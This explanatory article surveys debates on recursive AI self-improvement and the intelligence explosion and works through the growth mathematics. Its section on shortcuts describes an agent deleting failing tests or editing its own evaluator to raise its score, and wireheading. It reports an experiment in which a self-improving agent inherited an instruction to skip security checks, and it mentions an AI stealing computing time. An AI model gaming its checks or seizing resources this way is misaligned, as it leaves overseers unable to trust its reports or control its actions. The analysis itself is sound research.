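# Self-modification, recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion: how a self-changing AI could accelerate, and how shortcuts could ruin it

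## What self-modification, self-improvement and an intelligence explosion are

Self-modification is a system changing its own code, goals or way of learning, for better or worse. One claim in artificial intelligence (AI) is that a machine able to modify itself might become better at improving itself, so that each gain makes the next easier and its abilities soon far exceed those of humans. Another is that such a machine might ruin itself by making changes that are easy to make or that raise its score, and end up inactive, incompetent or pursuing a different goal.

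Runaway improvement is called the intelligence explosion, and a recognisable line of authors has written about it. Self-inflicted ruin has no such name or line of authors, and the ideas behind it come from decision theory, machine-learning research on gamed rewards, biology and experiments with programs that rewrite themselves. However, the mathematician John von Neumann described both outcomes together in a passage published in 1966, which Yampolskiy (2015) quotes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Von Neumann supposed that when automata build other automata, there is a critical size below which the process is "degenerative" and runs down, and above which it can become explosive, with each machine producing others more complex and more capable than itself.

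### Where the ideas came from

Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, would not take long to outstrip human powers, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations often drop this condition. Good thought it more likely than not that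 someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and he opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building one early.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, was more worried. In an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) used the term "ultimate risk" for designing programs that make themselves ever more powerful through learning and self-evolution. He thought people would be tempted to write such programs to gain power and to avoid the effort of working out what they want. With machines that powerful, "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough to put the machines' goals ahead of ours. Minsky was warning about careless human designers, but a machine that redesigns itself can be careless in the same way.

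Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, supplied the most famous term, the Singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used it to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which "our models must be discarded". The new intelligences would speed up progress, in part by creating still more intelligent ones on a still shorter time scale. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He named four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. His Singularity could therefore arrive without any machine modifying itself. He also allowed that it might never come, in which case hardware progress would level off because nobody could automate the design work.

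The word "singularity" has an older meaning in mathematics, where one kind of singularity is growth without bound as a finite date approaches. The quantity 1/(10 − t) grows this way as t approaches 10, while a quantity that doubles every year is still finite at every date. Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway", which would be a break in history but not a mathematical singularity of this kind.

The term "seed AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (1999) defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. In his account, the seed AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses that intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build nanotechnology. He said in the same post that he was not worried about such a machine turning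 on humanity, but he later abandoned that view and became one of the best-known people warning about AI.

### Changing, improving, and improving the improver

Good's machine builds other machines and Yudkowsky's rewrites itself, but a system could do either without getting any better. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, sorts software into three levels. Programs at the first level rewrite their own code without gaining ability, as computer viruses do to evade detection. Yampolskiy uses "self-modification" only for this level, but the wider sense, any change a system makes to itself, is more useful where the change may do damage. The second level is self-improvement, in which a program tunes itself to its task or its users. Genetic algorithms do this by generating variations and keeping those that score best. Gains are large at first and then shrink, and the underlying algorithm seldom becomes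 fundamentally more capable.

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is repeated improvement in which earlier gains make the system better at producing later ones. A program that speeds up other programs can work on its own source code without achieving RSI. In Yampolskiy's illustration, it might run 20% faster after one pass, gain another 3% on the next, and soon gain nothing. The gains stop because the faster version has no optimization techniques that the slower one lacked. Buying more memory isn't RSI either, since it makes a system faster without making it better at improving itself. Inventing a better kind of memory would be closer to RSI.

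Yampolskiy goes further and describes a true RSI system as one that escapes diminishing returns, with improvements growing more substantial over time. This nearly makes an intelligence explosion part of the definition of RSI. A definition that leaves this open is clearer, because recursive improvement can also stall. A system may become a slightly better researcher in every round while its problems get harder faster than it gets better. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which improvement feeds on itself and rapidly takes the system far beyond human ability. Its speed would depend partly on the generation time, which is the time one full round of the improvement loop takes.

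"Improvement" also needs a standard to be measured against. Yampolskiy asks which of two versions of a program is the improved one if one is better at chess and the other at poker. Whatever makes that judgment is usually called the evaluator. It can be a test suite, a benchmark, a reward model (a program trained to predict which outputs people would approve of), a proof checker or a person. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement and hold that the field's typical failures follow from dependence on it.

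The next version of a system is its successor, whether the system edits itself or builds a new one. The difference between these methods fades over many rounds. Yampolskiy points out that little of the original code may survive, which makes it unclear what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. He suggests thinking of the system as trying to create a different system that is better at the same goals. The difference can still matter for the risk of self-inflicted damage. A system that keeps running beside its successor can compare the two and discard the new one, whereas a system that edits its only running copy has to check the edit using judgement that the edit has altered.

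### Policy, learning bias and update rule

For systems built on large language models, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, offer a definition precise enough to apply. They divide a learning system into three parts. The task policy, h, is whatever does the job: a model, together with its prompts, memory, skills and tools. The learning bias, B, is the set of choices that govern how h gets revised, such as which data to train on, what objective to train towards and how to run the optimisation. The update rule, U, is the procedure that revises B. One round of improvement, with notation slightly simplified, looks like this:

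hₜ₊₁ = Learn(Bₜ, hₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

Here E is new experience and F is feedback on performance and on earlier attempts at improvement. The first line describes ordinary learning, in which the system updates what it does under its current learning choices. In the second line, U appears on both sides because the rule produces new learning choices and also a new version of itself, which takes over in the next round. Conventional machine learning changes only h. Meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, changes parts of B but leaves U as its human designers wrote it. Even Promptbreeder, a 2023 program that evolves both its task prompts and the prompts that mutate them, is not RSI on this account, because a fixed procedure still revises them.

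Pu and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a coding agent that keeps submitting patches without testing them. The objective, the external criteria for accepting a change and the resource budget stay fixed throughout.

In the simplest version the agent notices the habit and proposes a new line in its own prompt: run the tests before submitting. It tries the new prompt on coding tasks held back for the purpose, and keeps it if the results are better. That changes h. The model's weights, B and U all stay as they were, though the agent will now gather different experience because it works differently. (A reminder that applies to one submission and then vanishes would not count as a change to the system.)

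Suppose instead that the agent changes how it learns. It revises the rule that picks examples for its next training run, so that the run includes more corrected cases of missed tests. The current U generates one such rule from a count of failures, and a trial training run shows whether the resulting policy performs well. If it does, the agent keeps the rule for later training. This changes B, and therefore every policy that the agent will learn under the new rule.

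In the recursive version, the agent changes U, the procedure that wrote the selection rule. U used to adjust the rule directly from failure counts, and the agent proposes that it search among several candidate rules instead. Checking this change takes much longer, because a better U can be recognized only by the quality of later updates. The agent has to run trial improvement cycles under the new procedure, within the same total budget, and judge the resulting policies. An agent in a hurry could save time by skipping or shortening these trials.

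Pu and colleagues note that one prompt or module may serve several roles at once, and in a language model the weights used to write a patch can also be used to propose a selection rule. A model that becomes a better programmer may thereby become better at revising its own training, without a separate procedure for doing so. A definition based on effect, in which earlier gains help produce later ones, fits this case better than a definition based on components.

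### What a present-day system could change

A language model's behaviour depends first on its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. A system can change its weights by training itself further. Nobody can tell how its behaviour has changed just by reading the new weights, so anyone who wants to know must test it.

It can also change its training data by choosing or writing examples. Writing its own examples risks model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose variety and accuracy.

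The harness is the prompts, tools, memory and code around a model that turn it into an agent, a system that acts in a loop towards a goal. Because the harness is text and ordinary software, people can read it and the agent can edit it. Chen and colleagues call such editing the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. These edits accumulate from one task to the next, whereas polishing an answer improves only that answer.

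An agent that can edit its own evaluator, such as a test suite, can raise its score by doing better work or by making the tests easier, and you can't tell which from the score alone. Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish systems by whether the evaluator is fixed. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed evaluator outside it, while open-ended RSI also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, so that no fixed outside standard remains. They find that nearly all the work they survey is bounded. The coding agent that rewrites its own U would probably count as bounded too, since its acceptance criteria stay fixed, although Pu and colleagues present it as a case of RSI. Because usage varies, a claim that a system has achieved recursive self-improvement is clear only if it says which definition it uses.

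### Shortcuts and self-destruction

A shortcut is a change that a system adopts because it takes little effort or scores well, without good evidence that it preserves the system's purpose. Whether a change is a shortcut depends on the grounds for adopting it, not on its outcome. Many shortcuts do no harm, and a change that passed every reasonable test may still turn out badly. If the coding agent deleted a failing test to raise its pass rate, that would be a shortcut. So would adopting the new U after a single trial cycle because the full comparison would take much more work.

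Self-destruction is a system's loss, through its own changes, of the ability or the motive to pursue its original goals. The system need not stop running. The loss can take several forms:

- The system halts. An edit breaks the program, or the new version never starts, and nothing remains that could repair it.
- The system becomes inert. It runs, but does nothing towards its goals. Wireheading, obtaining reward by acting on the reward signal or its source, could end this way.
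- The system loses ability. It has the same goals and is worse at reaching them. Yampolskiy describes a slow route: bugs that do not hurt performance are hard to detect, so they pass from version to version and build on one another until the software malfunctions, misjudges its own successors or breaks down.
- Other goals replace the original ones. The system may be as capable as ever. The replacement can happen in a single edit or through drift, a gradual movement of goals or behaviour over many changes.

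Loss of ability is a matter of degree, and a system that gives up some skill at chess for much more skill at poker has not destroyed itself unless it was meant to play chess. It is harder to decide whose purposes count. Designers normally decide what a system is for, but its goals are whatever it in fact pursues, and the two can differ from the start. Theorists often write a system's goals as a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome. If a machine values only its reward signal and seizes control of that signal, it has failed its designers completely but may have lost nothing that it values.

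How much a self-changing system loses doesn't determine how much it harms people. A program that halts is usually harmless, unless something like a hospital relies on it. A program that keeps its abilities but changes its goals may be very dangerous. A system that has lost very little can also harm people. Pu and colleagues report an experiment on Hyperagents, a system whose improving part can rewrite both the agent that does the tasks and its own procedure. Researchers planted tasks with self-signed security certificates in its benchmark. The improving part then added a standing instruction to skip the check that a web connection is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. An agent like that can still complete its tasks, but its code endangers whoever runs it.

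## The argument from self-improvement to an intelligence explosion

Good argued in only a few sentences that an ultraintelligent machine would unquestionably lead to an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later spelled out the argument's assumptions in *The Singularity*. He calls a machine "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" if it is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within further decades. He uses "singularity" to mean this intelligence explosion, whether or not anything grows without bound.

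Most of the dispute is about getting from AI+ to AI++. Divided a little more finely than Chalmers divides it, the argument runs:

1. A machine can surpass people at designing AI.
2. Such a machine can design a machine better than itself.
3. Greater intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines.
4. The cycle repeats often enough, and each round is quick enough, to leave human ability far behind in a short time.
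5. Nothing stops it.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of these premises. Recursive self-improvement alone does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, since it might only speed up progress by some multiple, as Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* allows.

### Surpassing people at designing AI

Chalmers gives two reasons to think machines can reach human-level intelligence. First, the brain is itself a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster.

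To go beyond human-level intelligence, engineers need what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, since a more faithful copy of a brain is no smarter than the brain. Machine learning probably is, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm and run it for longer. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible if, as most computer scientists believe, solving some problems is far harder than checking their solutions. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) answer that McDermott's definition requires efficient solutions to whole classes of such problems, whereas an explosion requires only that a program far outperform people, who have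 no efficient solutions to those problems either.

François Chollet, creator of the Keras deep-learning library, made a more basic objection in a 2017 essay, that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that human intelligence is specialised for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus, and that a mind cannot become arbitrarily intelligent apart from its body, culture and surroundings. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.

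Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He pointed out that the real world has regularities, so performance averaged over all possible worlds is irrelevant. He compared ways of predicting a coin. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession, which after M heads and N tails gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), learns that bias within a couple of hundred tosses, and would also learn the bias of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. But it cannot detect a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails, which a person soon spots. Some learners are therefore more general than others in any orderly world, and the theorem gives no reason to think that humans are the most general possible.

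That answers the objection based on the theorem, and Chollet's examples are also dated. He cited the extremely narrow tasks that AI systems did at the time, such as playing Go or classifying images. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its language model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. The writer Salvaggio (2026) cites this figure in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* but argues that it proves less than it seems to.

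Salvaggio argues that code suits current training methods unusually well because a program can check whether an answer works, whereas open research has no such check. He describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. The papers' human authors then graded the results. The agents could set up the software for an experiment, but they did not absorb feedback or abandon approaches that were clearly failing. This is direct evidence about the skill in question, but it tells us more about when machines will surpass people than about whether they can. The timing is disputed. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months.

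Another objection is that "more intelligent" may not mean anything definite when applied to such different minds. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a recent paper, criticizes ranking all minds on a single scale because very capable systems may still fail at seemingly obvious tasks. Chalmers had anticipated this objection and showed that the argument can be made without the word "intelligent". It requires only some capacity, G, such that systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with still more G, and such that increases in G also bring increases in some other capacity, H, that people care about. Chalmers gives programming ability as an example of G. This leaves open how much H would increase. A machine could become explosively better at programming and only slowly better at biology or diplomacy. Chalmers suspected that enough capacities would rise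 together to make the explosion interesting, but he offered this as a hunch.

### From a better designer to a better machine

If a machine surpasses people at designing AI, it can design a better machine than any that people can design. People designed it, so it can design a machine better than itself. This reasoning is valid unless people have already built the best machine possible, which would be a strange coincidence. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, estimated that physics would allow a brain that runs a million times faster than ours and could do a year of thinking in 31 seconds.

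Salvaggio questions the word "self" in "self-improvement". Today's AI agents are many copies of one trained model, and he argues that improvement needs varied input, which copies of the same model do not supply. He compares a closed loop to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until it becomes a howl. In practice, people choose the tasks, write the tests that stand in for human judgement, and replace those tests when they stop being useful. If so, the "self" that improves is the whole company, including its people and its model.

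Good's conclusion still holds whether the designer is a single program or a laboratory full of programs and people, though a loop that has to wait for people may be much slower. Closed loops can also produce real improvement. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no human games, played against itself for three days and became far better at Go than any person. But AlphaGo Zero had a flawless evaluator, because the rules of Go determine who has won. Salvaggio's objection still applies to AI design, where no set of rules determines which of two designs is better.

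### Proportionate gains

The argument assumes that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in design ability. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the argument's most crucial assumption. If it holds, and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, the 49th is over a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if each gain is only half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

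His evidence for the thesis is thin. He observes that a relatively small difference in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average person led to a very large difference in what they designed, a computer versus nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this example comes from a single moment, the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him without being able to design a computer. And it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, as a chain of designers would require.

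Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish to catch go first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but only because enormous increases in labour and capital made up for an eighteenfold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research. Thorstad insists that the scarcity comes from the problem itself, so more intelligent researchers will face it too.

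This seems right, but it does not settle the matter. Improvements become harder to find, while a self-improving system also becomes better at finding them, and the outcome depends on which happens faster. Thorstad notes that many arguments for an explosion already include falling research productivity in their growth models. His examples do show that we can't assume proportionality without evidence.

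He also argues that intelligence rises more slowly than the inputs behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. However, whether gains are linear depends on the scale. In chess's Elo rating system, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so the same improvement in chess programs is linear in rating points and exponential in odds. Chalmers concedes that some rescaled measure of intelligence will almost always make his argument fail, and asks for a measure that fits ordinary judgements. Nobody has produced one that both sides accept, so the disagreement is partly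 about how to measure intelligence.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recasts the question as one about returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI uses its thinking to get faster hardware or better algorithms, which let it think more, and the question is how much each round returns. He presents the pessimistic answer fairly. Most search problems grow exponentially, so an amount of work w might return only log(w), and reinvesting that would return less and less until improvement stopped.

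He counters with the evolution of humans. Evolution did not need exponentially more time to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, yet the gain in practical ability was enormous. He calls this summary "incredibly oversimplified". This history is evidence that modest changes to a brain can greatly increase practical ability, but it is weaker evidence for proportionality, because the improved brains did not design the next ones.

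Chollet drew the opposite lesson from living people. He argued that if the brain were what mattered, people with exceptional IQs would solve the great outstanding problems and take over the world, and they don't. Yudkowsky replied that all humans are "the same make and model of car", so the variation among them shows little about what a different design could do. You couldn't learn from the smartest chimpanzee whether humans can reach the Moon. This is a good reply to Chollet, but it also weakens the Turing example, which draws a conclusion about all possible designers from a difference between two humans.

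### Repeating often and fast enough

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is the first nuclear reactor. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago stacked layers of uranium and graphite into a pile. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. Whether this reaction grows depends on k, the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the present one. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December his team slowly drew out the last control rod, k reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

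In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky drew two lessons from this. First, there may be a great difference between an AI in which each self-improvement triggers 0.9994 further ones and an AI in which it triggers 1.0006, just as the pile's behaviour changed abruptly even though the physicists added material slowly and steadily. Second, slow progress in AI research does not imply that a finished AI will improve slowly. The physicists took years to build the pile, but once it worked, the reaction ran at the speed of neutrons.

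If k stays at 0.9994, one improvement leads to about 1,667 in all before the process stops, while at 1.0006 the process never stops. In Fermi's pile k could stay constant because a brief reaction uses up almost none of the uranium. But a program that improves itself uses up the easy improvements, so a self-improving AI could start with k well above 1 and drop below 1 after a few rounds. The comparison explains what a threshold is but doesn't show that AI has one. In 2013 Yudkowsky added that he didn't intend it as an argument by analogy and was only starting with a simple process.

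It also shows how strongly the speed of growth depends on generation time. A neutron generation in the pile lasted about a tenth of a second on average, so the neutron level doubled in two minutes, or 1,200 generations. If each generation took a year, doubling at the same k would take more than eleven centuries. Fermi had time to react only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged late. Without that delay, a k of 1.0006 would have doubled the neutron level every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky fears an AI that can reinvest without delay, by rewriting its own code or by buying or stealing more computing time, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

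Thorstad doubts that so much of the work can avoid delay. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Better hardware still requires mines, factories and power stations. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky accepted that there would be losses of this kind, and guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster but could run experiments only on computers might make progress fifty times faster. His guess implies that about 2% of the work cannot speed up, compared with 10% in Thorstad's illustration. Neither figure was measured, and how much a shortage of computing power would slow such researchers is a large separate question.

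Even if the first rounds of self-improvement are quick, the pace might not last. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which was growing so fast in the mid-twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model had it becoming infinite by 2026, but births slowed. He thinks that predicting growth through several orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence.

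The economist Robin Hanson objects less to the idea of rapid growth than to the idea that it would happen inside one machine. In his debate with Yudkowsky, which began in 2008, he pointed out that toolmakers use tools, so different kinds of tool often improve one another in cycles. Occasionally a group of tools enters a storm of mutual improvement, but these storms usually run out quickly, and by Hanson's count no more than three in history have changed the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky later described him as believing that any one AI would contribute only a tiny part of the world's progress in computer science, although Hanson had not confirmed that this was a fair account. On this view AI speeds up the whole economy gradually, though Hanson predicted that the economy might come to double in anything from a month to a year.

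Yudkowsky replied that large groups of people combine their abilities poorly. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated online with help from four strong players. One game is slight evidence, and chess, unlike much other work, doesn't depend on laboratories or suppliers. But an AI that shared its thoughts directly with its copies would avoid one reason why crowds are inefficient, which is that people have to communicate by talking. Hanson's objection doesn't undermine most of the argument. If he is right, the explosion would be spread across an economy and no single system would get far ahead, which would change who ends up with power more than how fast ability grows.

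### What could stop it

Chalmers uses "defeater" for anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He doesn't define it more broadly, as anything that prevents an explosion, because that would make his conclusion trivially true. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motives, as when people decide not to build AI+ or forbid it, or when an AI+ is intelligent enough to see that creating a successor is not in its interests.

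He thought motives were the most likely reason an explosion might not happen, but he wasn't confident that people could keep holding back. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might try to prevent AI+, the consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power might then build it first. Yudkowsky prefers to set motives aside at first. He thinks most agents would have a reason to improve themselves, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more intelligence. He also sees little point in designing a machine to hold back unless it could otherwise improve dangerously fast.

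Self-improvement also faces physical limits. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times the diameter of an atom. Chollet thought that any self-improving system would run into bottlenecks and provoke reactions that would suppress it. Yudkowsky answered that intelligent agents work around obstacles, whereas a nuclear pile cannot push out the control rod that stops its reaction. He added that a limit is no comfort if it is high enough, since a supernova is extremely hot even though its temperature is finite. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how far above human ability the limits lie. If they lie well above the best humans but well short of AI++, Chalmers's conclusion is false, but machines could still outclass everyone.

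### Why science has not exploded

Human science is the hardest case for the argument to explain. Scientists build instruments and computers, which help them do better science and build better instruments. Chollet called science possibly the closest thing to a recursively self-improving AI that anyone can observe, but he judged that it progresses linearly. Physics, for example, arguably advanced no further between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, despite the new equipment.

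Yudkowsky's explanation in 2008 was that the loop never improved the brain itself. Discoveries help people make further discoveries, but the human brain is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. An AI could rewrite its equivalent of the brain. In 2017 he broadly agreed with Chollet that science had not sped up recently, but he blamed bureaucracy and the need for each person to learn everything from scratch, whereas software can be copied. He also objected that the world economy, which depends on science, has grown exponentially.

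The semiconductor figures suggest a simpler explanation that fits both sides. Better chips made chip research easier in some ways, but they didn't increase the supply of researchers, the scarcest input to that research. Firms had to hire them from a human population that grows slowly regardless of progress in chips. If AI systems do the research, better chips and programs mean more and better researchers, which closes the feedback loop. The history of science shows that a feedback loop can run for centuries without exploding, but not that a closed loop would do the same. To explode, a closed loop would have to improve research faster than the problem gets harder, and the chip problem became eighteen times harder in 43 years.

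If human science is no guide because scientists cannot rewrite their brains, as Yudkowsky argues, then the process he predicts has no close precedent, and estimates of its speed have to come from theory or from observing AI itself.

### Which premises are empirical

Only the step from a superior designer to a superior machine is nearly true by definition, and even that step assumes that a better machine is possible. The other steps are empirical. Researchers can test whether machines surpass people at designing AI by setting both to work on open problems, as in the experiment that Salvaggio describes. Once somebody fixes a scale, they can also test proportionality by measuring whether each more capable generation of AI contributes more or less to the next one for a given amount of effort. The speed of the cycle depends on how long training runs, experiments and construction take, and on how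 much of that time a cleverer researcher could save. Governments and companies can affect whether anything stops the process.

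## The mathematics of improvement that feeds on itself

Recent work on AI adapts an equation from economics that weighs human research effort against the growing difficulty of problems. The philosopher Toby Ord explains and corrects this adaptation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, August 2026).

### From researchers to a growth equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 that technology improves at the rate

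dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each of them is. The exponent λ (lambda) is normally no higher than 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the speed of progress.

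β (beta) represents how much harder ideas get to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves whenever technology doubles. A fixed number of researchers therefore can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones suggested that technology had still grown exponentially because the population had too.

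Research by machines changes L. Suppose that AI systems can do research as well as people, and let A measure how efficiently they use computing power, so that doubling A lets a laboratory run twice as many of them on the same chips. If C is the amount of computing power, the amount of AI labour is

L = C A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

New chips take years to arrive, so C is roughly constant during a fast process. Writing k for δC^λ and r for 1 + λ − β leaves the standard model:

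dA/dt = k A^r

The returns exponent, r, measures how strongly current capability speeds up further improvement. Greater efficiency means more researchers, which adds λ to the exponent, but new ideas also become harder to find, which subtracts β. The growth rate keeps rising if λ is larger than β, which puts r above 1, and keeps falling if λ is smaller, although A itself still grows.

### A worked example

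Let A start at 1 and let k be 0.7 a year, so that A initially grows at a rate of 70% a year whatever the value of r. When r is exactly 1, A equals e^(0.7t) after t years, which is ordinary exponential growth. For any other r, the solution is

A = [1 − 0.7(r − 1)t]^(−1/(r − 1))

| Years | A if r = 0.8 | A if r = 1 | A if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 15 |
| 5 | 14 | 33 | 412 |
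| 7 | 30 | 134 | about 310 million |
| 7.14 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After a year the three cases are almost the same. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. When r is 1, every doubling takes just under a year. When r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 7.14 years, at which point A has a mathematical singularity.

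Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual claim is only that the curve may fit part of the growth, until a limit missing from the equation takes over. In the same way, exponential growth describes a population until food runs short.

### Improvement comes in rounds

The standard model treats every improvement, however small, as if it took effect at once. In practice a laboratory has to find a better design, train a system and test it before that system can help to design the next one. Ord therefore counts rounds. If f(A) is the gain from one round, then

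Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Suppose the gain is A². In the standard model, this means an r of 2, and A reaches infinity in finite time. If improvement happens in rounds instead, A starts at 1 and goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is still finite after any finite number of rounds. If every round takes at least some minimum time, whether a year or a second, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and there is no singularity however much A gains in each round.

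A singularity therefore requires the generation time, the time one full round takes, to shrink towards zero. Ord retells a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Computers had been doubling in speed at regular intervals. Once AI systems do the research behind this progress, each doubling also doubles the speed of the researchers, which halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year and the third takes half a year. The total approaches 4 years without passing it, so infinitely many doublings happen within that time.

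If every doubling took 2 years instead, computers would be only 4 times as fast after 4 years. In a more realistic case between these two, the doublings get shorter as Solomonoff described but never take less than a month. The first five take about 3 years and 10 months, and after that speed doubles every month. This is ordinary exponential growth with no singularity, but it multiplies speed by 4,096 every year.

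The generation time also has to shrink fast enough. If successive generations take 1 year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time still grows without limit, though slowly. A million generations take about 14.4 years. This would happen if the nth generation of computers were n times as fast as the first. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that this speed-up would not be enough for a singularity, but a speed-up of n² would.

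Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. Huge gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. For example, a loop that multiplies A by 2^A every round has no singularity if round n takes 1/n years. But a loop that adds only 1/n to A in round n does have one if that round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter.

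How short real rounds could get depends on what they improve. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips takes decades, finding a better way of training models takes months, and changing an agent's harness takes seconds. The very short rounds change only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research, so repeating them would probably stop producing gains if nothing else changed. Training runs for the largest models can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). AI researchers might shorten these runs with more efficient methods, or avoid them by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training. Nobody knows how much time either approach could save, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that any of these kinds of round could become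 arbitrarily short.

### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

Because every r above 1 gives a singularity in the standard model, it is easy to assume that accelerating growth must always lead to one. Even without rounds, this is false. Ord's counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate here is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the growth rate rises so slowly that A is finite at every date. Research might follow this equation if A were the number of AI researchers and each learned a little from the others, so that each one's contribution was proportional to log A. Growth that is faster than exponential but always finite is rare in continuous models, though it becomes the normal result of accelerating growth once rounds have a minimum length.

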